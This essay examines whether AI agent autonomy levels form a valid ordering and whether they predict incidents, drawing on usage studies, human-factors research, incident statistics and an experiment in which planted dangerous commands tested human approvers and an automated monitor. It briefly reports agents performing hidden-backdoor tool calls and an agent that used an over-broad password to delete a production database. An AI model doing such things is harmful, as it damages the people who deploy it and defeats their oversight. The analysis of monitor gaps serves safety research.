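Some sets of agents have no complete ranking to begin with. Suppose an administrator can give an agent three permissions: to read customer records, to change files and to send messages outside the company. There are eight possible combinations, and therefore 28 pairs of combinations. One agent clearly has more access than another if it has all the other agent's permissions and at least one more. This settles 19 of the pairs but leaves nine:

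| Kind of pair | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One permission against a different one | Read against send | 3 |
| Two permissions against a different two | Read and change against read and send | 3 |
| One permission against the other two | Send against read and change | 3 |

Mathematicians call this a partial order, because only some pairs can be ranked. The share of pairs that can't be ranked grows quickly with the number of permissions. Ten yes-or-no permissions give 1,024 combinations, and about 89% of pairs can't be ranked this way.

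A designer can still rank the combinations in a single order, for example by counting permissions. This puts an agent that can read records and change files above one that can only send messages. That ranking may suit a company that mainly fears data loss, but not one that mainly fears spam sent in its name. The ranking depends on a judgment about which harms matter more, and the designer should state that judgment.

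Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, gives a clear example of a ladder built from a grid. The guide, written for the software company PostHog, helps programmers decide how much of a task to hand over. It asks whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is cheap to undo, and turns the answers into four levels:

| | Costly to undo | Cheap to undo |
|---|---|---|
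| Hard to check | Level 0: agent as assistant | Level 1: human-in-the-loop |
| Easy to check | Level 2: agent delegation | Level 3: self-driving mode |

Level 3 ranks highest because its tasks are easy to check and their mistakes are easy to undo, and level 0 ranks lowest because its tasks have neither advantage. Levels 1 and 2 have no natural order, because level 2 work is easier to check but level 1 mistakes are easier to undo. To move a task from level 1 to level 2, a programmer would have to make the work easier to check and its mistakes harder to undo. Yoon's advice for level 1 includes setting a measurable goal and having a language model judge the work. If this makes the task easy to check, it moves straight to level 3.

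Yoon could reply that the levels rank how much people can delegate, and the examples fit this. One of PostHog's engineers barely read the code of a new database query parser, a level 2 task, because an automatic check could compare its results with the right answers. Another engineer made some code more readable, a level 1 task, mostly by hand. The order may therefore hold for the amount of human work, but the two questions alone don't establish it. The order doesn't hold for danger, because mistakes at level 2 are the ones that are hard to undo.

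A ladder can also describe a typical path through a grid. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) separates agency, how far a person lets one agent go alone, from orchestration, the coordination of many agents. Osmani writes that the features of current coding tools "don't fit onto a single ladder", then presents six levels in which agency grows first and orchestration begins near the top. These levels suit someone who learns to trust one agent before running ten. A programmer who runs ten agents at once and approves every command from each has no obvious place in them, because they would be at level 4 by the number of agents but level 1 by the approvals.

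Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, argue that single ladders group characteristics arbitrarily and can't tell many possible systems apart. Their framework rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, including human intervention, oversight and how fast its environment changes. That allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, profiles. If all of them were equally common, fewer than 3% of pairs could be ranked without deciding which dimensions matter more. The share is probably higher for real systems, because some characteristics tend to occur together, but this needs checking. Porter and colleagues also note that the same number can mean different things in different industries. A level 3 car relies on a person as its fallback, but a level 3 ship on one maritime scale doesn't.

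### Signs of oversight in Claude Code

Measurements of one product in use can also conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. It uses "autonomy" loosely to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

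A scale based on approval settings would rate experienced users as giving the agent more autonomy, while one based on interruptions would rate them as giving it less. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. Someone who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still didn't interrupt about 91% of turns.

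Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks. All the users in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 were unusually heavy users, and some may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

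Task complexity produced a similar conflict:

| Comparison | Sign of more autonomy | Sign of less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced against new Claude Code users | Automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, up from about 20% | Interruptions in about 9% of turns, up from 5% |
| Complex against very simple tasks | A human involved in 67% of tool calls by customers' agents, down from 87% | Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often |

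Even for turn length, the trend depends on which statistic is used. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Longer turns and fewer interventions could therefore partly reflect a more useful agent, not only a change in how closely people watch it.

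Anthropic also had Claude score 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as sending an email. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. The researchers grouped similar actions and averaged the scores in each group.

| Group of actions | Average autonomy | Average risk |
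|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who request them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding a backdoor that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

An agent that sends reminders has a lot of autonomy but can do little harm, while one that moves chemicals under close instructions can do more harm. A regulator who used autonomy to judge risk would rank these groups in the wrong order. Few groups scored high on both autonomy and risk, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest, such as those involving backdoors, were security tests. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop.

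Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgment instead of defining each score, and describes the results as "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements". That is close to an ordinal scale, but averaging the scores assumes that the steps between them are equal. Health checks (8.0) would probably still average higher than chemicals (2.9) under most other numberings of the levels, but two groups at 7.6 and 7.7 might switch order. The same model also gave both scores, so how alarming an action sounded could have influenced both.

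In manual checks, Claude was almost always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, it may count the person who wrote the text an agent is moderating, even though that person has no control over the agent. The true share of calls with a human in the loop is therefore probably below 73%. Privacy limits prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and they couldn't tell whether a trade was real or whether someone reviewed an action later. They also sampled individual calls, so jobs with many steps, such as programming, count more heavily than jobs with few.

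Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a human to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company sells agents that an approval requirement would slow down, so its evidence deserves a close look. The usage data support the narrower claim that approval settings alone are a poor measure of oversight. They don't show that experienced users catch the mistakes that matter, because the study didn't compare the harm that occurred under the two styles of supervision.

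### The older dispute over levels of automation

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, have argued about levels for years. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advising the US defence secretary recommended that the Department of Defense abandon them. The task force had reviewed many studies of levels funded by the department and found them unhelpful for designing autonomous systems. One system can be at several levels at once, since a drone might navigate alone while a person chooses what it photographs. The task force also thought that levels drew designers' attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator.

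Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, objected more directly to the ranking, writing that "levels aren't consistently ordinal". They split autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were higher on self-sufficiency than on self-directedness, because mistakes would have been so expensive that their operators let them do less alone than they could. A simple program that runs unsupervised in a situation it can't handle is higher on self-directedness, and a single level can't show which of the two is more autonomous.

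Some airlines defined strict levels of automation for their pilots. After using them, several concluded that the levels "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist", according to a 2013 report by an aviation working group, quoted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018). Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, much as an administrator can with an agent's permissions. The airlines then let pilots choose a suitable combination without assigning it a level.

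The main evidence for levels is a 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The meta-analysis tested whether more automation improves performance while the automation works but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

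Defenders of levels combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. To rank the degrees, they divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Other things being equal, a system counted as more automated if it automated a later stage, had a higher level within a stage, or both. The rule couldn't rank two systems if one had a higher level but automated only an earlier stage. However, none of the experiments included such a pair. The defenders thus accepted that degrees of automation have only a partial order, and tested them where the order was clear.

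For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match. It is 1 if an outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and around 0 if there is no consistent direction. They then averaged the taus across experiments:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
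| Performance when people must take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The pattern fits the lumberjack effect, although the evidence is strong only for performance while the automation works. Six experiments compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped to choose an action. Across these experiments, the average tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The −0.90 comes from at most four experiments, since the other two didn't measure failures.

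Results also varied a lot around the averages. With more automation, people reported a much higher workload in two experiments and a much lower one in six. The method is coarse too, because it treated any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie. An experiment with only two degrees of automation could therefore only score −1, 0 or 1.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results apply to complex jobs, because 14 of the 18 experiments used students. In the other four, the taus for performance while the automation worked were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, which shows no consistent effect. They then tested the predictions with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that awareness of the situation rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction, and that the predicted effects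 on workload and on handling failures didn't appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. The automation guided operators through procedures, but the failure was in a valve in the plant. Automation that helps people manage faults, and keeps working, might well improve their response to a broken valve. The measure of awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were, and there were only eight crews in each condition. The operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did follow the prediction. These objections are serious, especially the one about the valve, but Wickens and colleagues conceded that the effect's relevance to complex real work remains open. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their doubts in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

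The defenders accept that the levels could be improved. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of the concerns about using it in design. A NASA presentation suggests that showing operators what the automation is doing could reduce the problems after a failure while keeping the benefits.

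For AI agents, the meta-analysis supports careful comparisons more than it supports a universal order of levels. A researcher can compare the same coding agent with and without its approval prompt, because only one thing changes. It is harder to order an agent that plans alone but seeks approval and one that follows a person's plan unattended, because each has more autonomy in a different respect, and the meta-analysis avoided such comparisons. Even where the order is clear, it isn't a ranking of safety, because more automation can improve results in normal operation and worsen them after a failure.

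### Checking every step

A validator can test the order with records of how deployments are set up and how they behave. If the features are yes-or-no, the simplest method is Guttman scaling, which the sociologist Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s. It tests whether the features are cumulative, meaning that any agent with a rarer feature also has all the more common ones. If they are, the validator can tell which features an agent has from how many it has.

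Suppose 100 deployments have the following features, where "alone" means without asking anyone:

| Deployments | Edits files alone | Runs commands alone | Publishes changes alone | Starts tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No | No | No |
| 20 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | No | No | No | Yes |

The first five rows fit the scale perfectly. The 20 deployments in the last row are monitoring agents, which start work on a schedule but ask before they change anything. Each has one feature, so the scale predicts that it edits files alone and doesn't start tasks alone. Both predictions are wrong, which makes 40 errors among 400 answers. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of answers that the scale predicts correctly:

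1 − 40/400 = 0.90.

This just reaches the conventional minimum, although one deployment in five doesn't fit. The coefficient looks high partly because guessing the more common answer for each feature would already get 66% right. The scale closes about 70% of the gap between that and a perfect score, which also passes the usual threshold of 60%. A validator should therefore examine the patterns that don't fit as well as the coefficient. Here, removing "starts tasks alone" leaves three features that form a perfect scale, which suggests recording that feature separately.

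The features can form an order without measuring autonomy. Codex's sandbox modes would pass this test easily because OpenAI designed each one to include the previous one. That result would confirm how the settings work without showing how independently the agents behave.

For attributes that come in amounts, the validator can check whether the amount rises with each level. Suppose agents at levels 1 to 5 work for an average of 5, 15, 40, 25 and 120 minutes without human involvement. These times can be averaged because minutes, unlike levels, have equal steps. The average falls from level 3 to level 4, even though level and average time have a high rank correlation of 0.9. A straight line fitted to the five averages doesn't show the drop either, because it rises by 24 minutes at every level.

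A model with a separate term for each boundary reveals it:

minutes = a + b₂L₂ + b₃L₃ + b₄L₄ + b₅L₅

L₂ is 1 for a deployment at level 2 or above and 0 otherwise, L₃ is 1 at level 3 or above, and so on. Each b is then the change from one level to the next. In this example the changes are +10, +25, −15 and +95 minutes. If the levels rank agents by time without human involvement, none of the changes should be negative.

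The estimate for each boundary needs a margin of error. If the change between levels 3 and 4 could plausibly be anywhere from −40 to +10 minutes, the study has too few deployments to show that the order fails. If the range is −20 to −10 minutes, the order fails for this attribute in the sample. The drop may still come from the tasks rather than the design of the levels, because companies might give level 4 agents more consequential tasks, which need more approvals. The validator can test this by giving agents at both levels the same tasks. If the drop remains, the designers could merge the two levels, redefine them or stop claiming that they rank agents by how long they work alone.

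The validator can also reverse the model, to see which features put an agent above each boundary. For boundary k and a feature x, such as automatic approval, the model is

log[P(level ≥ k) / P(level < k)] = aₖ + bₖx.

The usual version, the proportional odds model, uses the same b at every boundary. Letting b vary shows whether the feature matters more at some boundaries than at others. If control of the plan mostly determines which agents are rated above level 2, and automatic approval mostly determines which are rated above level 3, raters are using different properties at different boundaries. The designers should then either give evidence that the two properties rise together or report them separately.

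## Testing whether levels predict incidents

An autonomy scale can have reliable ratings and properly ordered levels and still fail to forecast harm. A level might also forecast incidents only because it correlates with something simpler. For example, companies might connect their most autonomous agents to live databases, and that connection might cause the damage. A level's incremental validity is how much it improves a forecast that already uses such simpler facts. An insurer who knows only the level can use it even without incremental validity, since a rough forecast is better than none. A regulator who wants companies to lower their agents' levels also needs incremental validity, because lowering an agent's level won't prevent incidents that its access causes.

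### Defining incidents and measuring use

The validator should write down what counts as an incident before seeing any data. For the online shop, the rule might cover any agent action that destroys data, shows it to someone who shouldn't see it or spends money by mistake, if staff need more than an hour to fix the problem. The rule shouldn't mention approval. If "acting without required approval" counted as an incident, an agent that never needs approval could never have one, so agents at the highest level would look safest by definition.

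Serious incidents need to be counted separately. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, describe a quality programme at Hewlett-Packard that cut software defect density by a factor of six in nine years, but critical and serious defects fell only by a factor of 2.5. Anyone looking only at the total would have overestimated the programme's effect on the defects that mattered most.

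A programmer who watches every command also sees a mistake at once, while an unattended agent's mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. If the study relies on complaints, unattended agents could look safer than they are. The validator can reduce this bias by searching the logs of all deployments in the same way and having people who don't know an agent's level decide whether an event meets the definition.

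Researchers next need to measure exposure, the amount of use over which they count incidents. Suppose two agents each cause three incidents in a quarter, but one makes 10,000 tool calls and the other makes 300,000. The first has 30 incidents per 100,000 calls and the second has one.

The choice of exposure unit can make one level look safer than another. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, where an automated check reviews its actions, than it did under the previous default. If auto mode sessions also contain more work, an incident rate per session will make auto mode look worse than a rate per tool call would.

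Tool calls are a poor unit for measuring some risks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that many agents keep their permissions and credentials long after their intended use. An idle agent makes no tool calls, but a thief can still use its credentials. The number of days a credential exists would be a better measure of the risk from stolen credentials.

Raters should assign levels at the start, and the validator should then track the deployments for incidents. If raters rate an agent after it has deleted a database, the company may already have turned on approval prompts, and the incident would be recorded under a low level. When a deployment's settings change during the study, it needs a new entry. An agent that spends 40 days at level 2 and 50 days at level 4 adds 40 days of exposure to level 2 and 50 to level 4, and each incident counts toward the level that applied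 when it happened.

### The regression

Poisson regression is a standard method for counts of rare events. A simple version for this study is

log μ = log E + b₀ + b₁H + b₂A + b₃T

where the terms have these meanings:

- μ is the number of incidents that the model expects for a deployment.
- E is the deployment's exposure, here in units of 10,000 tool calls. Statisticians call log E an offset, because the model adds it without estimating a coefficient for it. Twice as many calls therefore mean twice as many expected incidents.
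- b₀ sets the starting rate, which applies to an agent below level 4 that can't change live systems and does routine work.
- H is 1 if the agent is at level 4 or above, and 0 otherwise.
- A is 1 if the agent can change live systems.
- T is 1 if its tasks include a riskier type of work, such as reconfiguring servers.

Because the model adds logarithms, each feature multiplies the rate. Suppose the starting rate is 0.02 incidents per 10,000 calls, and the study estimates that a high level multiplies it by 1.5, access to live systems by 4 and riskier work by 2. An agent at level 4 that can change live systems, does routine work and makes 50,000 calls has an expected count of

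5 × 0.02 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.6.

Its chance of at least one incident is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%.

The multiplier for the level, e^(b₁), is the main result. If it is 1, the level does not help predict incidents once we know the agent's access, use and type of task. The estimate needs a margin of error, which may be very wide because incidents are rare.

A scale can do well without the other terms and badly with them. Suppose a study of 20 million tool calls produces these results:

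| Deployments | Million tool calls | Incidents | Incidents per million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below level 4, no access to live systems | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Below level 4, access to live systems | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 4 or above, no access to live systems | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Level 4 or above, access to live systems | 8 | 40 | 5 |

In this example, agents at level 4 or above have 4.2 incidents per million calls, three times the rate of 1.4 for the other agents. Among agents with the same access, those at level 4 or above have the same rate as the others. The level therefore has predictive validity but no incremental validity over access.

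Leaving access out of the model can also hide a link between autonomy level and incidents. If careful companies keep the agents with the most access at low autonomy levels, higher autonomy could appear to have no effect on incidents, or even to prevent them.

Autonomy may also matter only when an agent has enough access to do damage. The validator can test this by adding a term b₄HA, which lets the effect of a high autonomy level differ between agents with and without access to live systems.

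The basic model assumes that incidents are independent and that the variance of incident counts equals their mean. A faulty update could hit 30 of one company's agents on the same afternoon, and treating those incidents as independent would make the estimates look more certain than they are. A negative binomial model allows for more variation, and the margins of error should account for correlation between deployments at the same company.

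The best way to check the forecast is to fit the model with and without the level on earlier data, such as the first six months, then use both versions to predict incidents in the next six. One way to score each prediction is y log μ − μ, where μ is the predicted number of incidents, y is the actual number, and higher scores are better. Suppose one version predicts 0.2 incidents for a deployment and the other predicts 0.6. If one incident happens, they score about −1.81 and −1.11. If none happens, they score −0.2 and −0.6. The level improves the forecast if the version that includes it has the higher total score across all deployments.

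### The Cloud Security Alliance's incidents

The Cloud Security Alliance has a scale that would suit this kind of test. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, by the Alliance's chief executive (Reavis, 2026), proposes six levels. At level 0, the AI only supplies information. A person approves every action at level 1 and a whole plan at level 2. At level 3, the agent acts alone within set boundaries, such as a $1,000 spending limit, and asks a person when it reaches them. At level 4, people mainly watch for anomalies, and at level 5, the agent can set its own goals.

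The controls become stricter with each level. A level 1 agent needs a gate that holds each action until someone approves it, a level 3 agent needs software that enforces its boundaries, and a level 4 agent needs continuous monitoring and a way to shut it down at once. Reavis also suggested that a company might review a level 1 agent once a year and a level 4 agent every week.

The alliance's framework also says that incidents from January to March 2026 support its principles, because the agents involved lacked the controls it requires at their level. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't show how many agents lacked the same controls but had no incident.

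Suppose investigators examine 20 incidents, each involving a different agent, and find that 16 of the agents lacked some control. What this means depends on how common the control is among all agents. The table assumes that there are 1,000 of them and that they do similar amounts of work:

| Share of all agents that lack the control | Incident rate without the control | Incident rate with the control | Apparent effect of lacking it |
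|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 of 400 (4%) | 4 of 600 (0.7%) | Six times the risk |
| 80% | 16 of 800 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | No difference |
| 95% | 16 of 950 (1.7%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | About a fifth of the risk |

In every row, 80% of the agents in incidents lacked the control. If 80% of all agents also lack it, the incidents show no added risk. Even ten incidents that all involved agents without the control would not be conclusive. If 80% of all agents lack it, that result would occur about 11% of the time even if incidents were unrelated to the control.

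A long list of required controls makes the problem worse. If a level requires 20 controls, and each agent has an independent 95% chance of having each one, about 64% of agents will lack at least one. An investigator who looks for a missing control after an accident will therefore usually find one. It's also easier to decide which level an agent was at, and which controls it should have had, once everyone knows what went wrong.

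An investigation can sometimes reveal a cause without a comparison group, as the alliance could reply. At PocketOS, an agent found a password with blanket access and used it to delete a database. An engineer doesn't need statistics to see that the password should have had narrower permissions. That supports a specific control in a specific case, but it doesn't show that agents at level 4 have more incidents than agents at level 2, or that the controls assigned to level 4 are the right ones for it.

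A case-control study could answer the broader question without following every agent. For each incident, researchers would pick five tool calls at random from all the calls that agents made in the same month. Raters who didn't know which calls had led to incidents would record the level, access and controls of the agent behind each call. Busy agents would appear more often in the comparison group, so the comparison would account for how much each agent was used. If agents without a control made 80% of the ordinary calls and 95% of the calls that led to incidents, the incident rate per call would be nearly five times as high without the control as with it.

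Reavis's proposal is more cautious than the later claim about incidents. He writes that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, since level 3 autonomy over easily reversible actions is very different from level 3 autonomy over payments. The alliance already has a separate risk score that combines autonomy with access, the importance of the system and how far damage could spread. Reavis also leaves open how an auditor would verify that an agent works at its claimed level.

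The alliance has surveyed companies about both autonomy and incidents. According to TechIntelPro, 65% had experienced incidents with AI agents and 13% described their agents as fully autonomous. Another 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks, with human review for riskier ones. These figures don't show whether the 13% had more incidents per company than the rest. Even if they did, the cause might be the number of agents rather than their autonomy, because a company with 500 agents has more chances of an incident than a company with two.

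Companies may also struggle to supply better figures, because a company can't calculate how often its agents fail if it doesn't know how many it runs. In the same survey, 68% said they were highly confident they could see which agents they had, but 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year.

### Crashes and missing mileage

Car regulators know about many crashes but also have trouble measuring exposure. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while automation is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA publishes the reports separately for SAE Level 2 driver assistance and for automated driving systems, which are Level 3 or above.

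NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted its crash data for the number of vehicles on the road or the distance they travel. Manufacturers have those figures but don't report them to the agency. Suppose there were 500 reported crashes with Level 2 systems and 100 with automated driving systems. If the Level 2 cars had driven 5 billion miles and the automated cars 50 million, the rates would be 0.1 and 2 crashes per million miles. If both groups had driven 500 million miles, the rates would be 1 and 0.2, and the ranking would reverse.

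The definition of a reportable crash has also differed between levels. Under the rules described on NHTSA's data page, a Level 2 crash counts only if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, some crashes with less serious injuries or only property damage also count. NHTSA chose the stricter rule for these systems because they are more automated. This is sensible for watching new technology closely, but raw counts would make the higher levels look worse even if the cars crashed equally often. The agency's 2026 notice on the amended rules applies some thresholds to both groups, including deaths and hospital treatment, so comparing only those outcomes would be fairer.

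Even then, crashes of cars with Level 2 systems can be easier to miss. NHTSA notes that most of these cars are privately owned, many can record only limited data, and the manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner contacts it.

In a 2026 comment, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked NHTSA to require standard reports of miles travelled. Auto Innovators, which represents the car industry, also complains that the data lack this context, although manufacturers hold the missing figures. As Traffic Technology Today reported when the first data came out, the data can't be used to compare manufacturers' safety.

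Adjusting for mileage alone would not isolate the effect of the level, because motorway miles and city miles carry different risks. Comparing a Level 2 system used mainly on motorways with a Level 4 taxi in a city centre also requires adjusting for the type of road, which corresponds to the type of task in the regression for agents.

Public lists of agent incidents, like lists of crashes, don't show how much each agent was used. The AI Agent Index found known incidents or security concerns for 8 of its 30 agents, but popular agents have more opportunities to fail and attract more researchers looking for flaws. An incident database would be much more useful if the companies that run agents also reported tool calls by level, access and type of task. Vendors could supply at least some of this data, since Anthropic has already published an analysis of its customers' tool calls.

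### What studies of process maturity found

Studies of software companies usually included a measure of exposure, such as lines of code, and their results are the best precedent for defenders of levels. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared 34 projects in one division at different levels of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). It measured size in millions of lines of code, converted to a common standard so that projects in different programming languages could be compared.

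| CMM level | Projects | Defects per million lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Not available |
| 2 | 9 | 890 |
| 3 | 5 | 411 |
| 4 | 8 | 205 |
| 5 | 9 | 126 |

Defects fell by roughly half with each step up in level. If agent levels predicted incidents this well, insurers would use them. But the projects assessed their own levels, many were unfinished, and Motorola was running other programmes to improve quality at the same time. The figures also count defects that the company found during development, not failures that its customers experienced. The levels predicted productivity and speed less well, since both got worse between levels 2 and 3.

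Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) tried to separate the level from simpler explanations in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, a study of 30 software products at one large company. Higher CMM levels were associated with higher quality. The better processes required extra work, but the higher quality saved more work than they added, so products took less time and effort overall.

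*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier paper by the same team, sets out the model, which predicts the logarithm of a product's quality from the logarithms of its process maturity, size and complexity. Including size and complexity matters because a large or complicated product tends to have more defects whatever the company's level. After allowing for both, higher maturity was still associated with higher quality. A 1% improvement in quality was in turn associated with a 0.45% shorter development time and 0.61% less effort. The gains in quality became smaller with each round of improvement, which suggests that a step between two low levels may matter more than a step between two high ones.

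The 2011 study by Harter and colleagues is the closest template for a test of incremental validity. They had records of 7,545 defects from one company, which rose from CMM level 1 to level 5 over 20 years while it built a large inventory system. They started with a model that contained only the size, complexity and ambiguity of each project, then added the CMM level, and finally added terms to test whether the level mattered more for some projects than for others.

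The level added some predictive information. During development, one extra level was associated with a reduction of about 2.7 percentage points in the chance that a defect was severe (p = 0.03), when about 58% of defects were severe overall. The evidence was stronger for defects that users found after release (p < 0.01). Higher levels helped most with large or complex projects and helped less when the requirements were unclear.

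However, each case in this model is a defect that someone has already found, so the model estimates how likely a defect is to be severe, not how many defects a project will have. Harter and colleagues rely on earlier studies for that number. An agent study built the same way would show whether agents at higher levels have worse incidents, but not whether they have more of them.

The level also rose almost steadily with time, falling only once, from 3 to 2 in the thirteenth year, and soon recovering. Harter and colleagues point out that studying one company avoids many differences between companies. But their main equations include no term for the year, so better tools or more experienced staff could account for part of the level's apparent effect.

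Studies that cover many companies have been less encouraging. *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) tested whether projects rated higher at working out what their software needed to do also had better results on six measures: budget, schedule, customer satisfaction, meeting the requirements, productivity and staff morale. It used assessors' ratings of 56 projects in 29 organisations from the SPICE trials.

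El Emam and Birk analysed organisations with more than 50 computing staff separately from smaller ones, which gave them 12 correlations. Only one was both large enough to matter and statistically significant, a correlation of −0.625 between the rating and productivity in the larger organisations. Productivity scores ran from 1 for "excellent" to 4 for "poor", so the negative sign means that organisations with higher ratings tended to be more productive. None of the correlations in the smaller organisations reached 0.3, the minimum they considered worth pursuing.

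The one success in 12 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the estimate was more than four times its standard error. A bigger concern is that the results came from a questionnaire, usually completed by the person who had sponsored the assessment. Someone who has paid for an assessment and knows the rating may describe a highly rated project more generously. El Emam and Birk also warned that studies with disappointing results may go unpublished, particularly in an industry with a large financial interest in assessments.

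Their paper contains a useful warning about combined scores as well. Suppose a level is the sum of k features, after putting them all on a common scale. If the average correlation of a feature with the outcome is r, and the average correlation between two features is c, the correlation of the combined score with the outcome is

kr / √(k + k(k − 1)c).

With five features, r = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the result is about 0.38, nearly twice the correlation of a typical feature. A scale that combines autonomy, access and generality may therefore predict incidents better than any of the three alone. El Emam and Birk concluded that such combined scores are most useful for choosing a supplier and much less useful for deciding what to improve. The same is probably true of a combined agent level.

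### The approval experiment

Most autonomy scales put an agent that asks before every action near the bottom, and rules based on them usually treat lower levels as safer. In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence against that assumption when it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. It reported an experiment and a comparison of real sessions, and the experiment is much stronger evidence.

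A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also used auto mode's automated check to evaluate the same commands.

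The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, so we can work out the rest of the table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both safeguards together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if the two kinds of mistake had been unrelated, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

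The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance didn't change with session length. A rule that requires an agent to ask more often could therefore make each approval less useful.

Real programmers may be more careful with their own work than paid testers with someone else's. Anthropic's usage data don't show whether they are. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may simply want a different design, but the figure suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a command. If so, a person who approves one plan at level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's scale might supervise more effectively than one who approves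 60 commands at level 1.

The experiment measured how many dangerous commands each safeguard stopped, not how many incidents followed, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmless commands the check would have blocked. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the check is useful, but some of those blocks could be false alarms. Willison agrees that constant approval requests wear people out, but he points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

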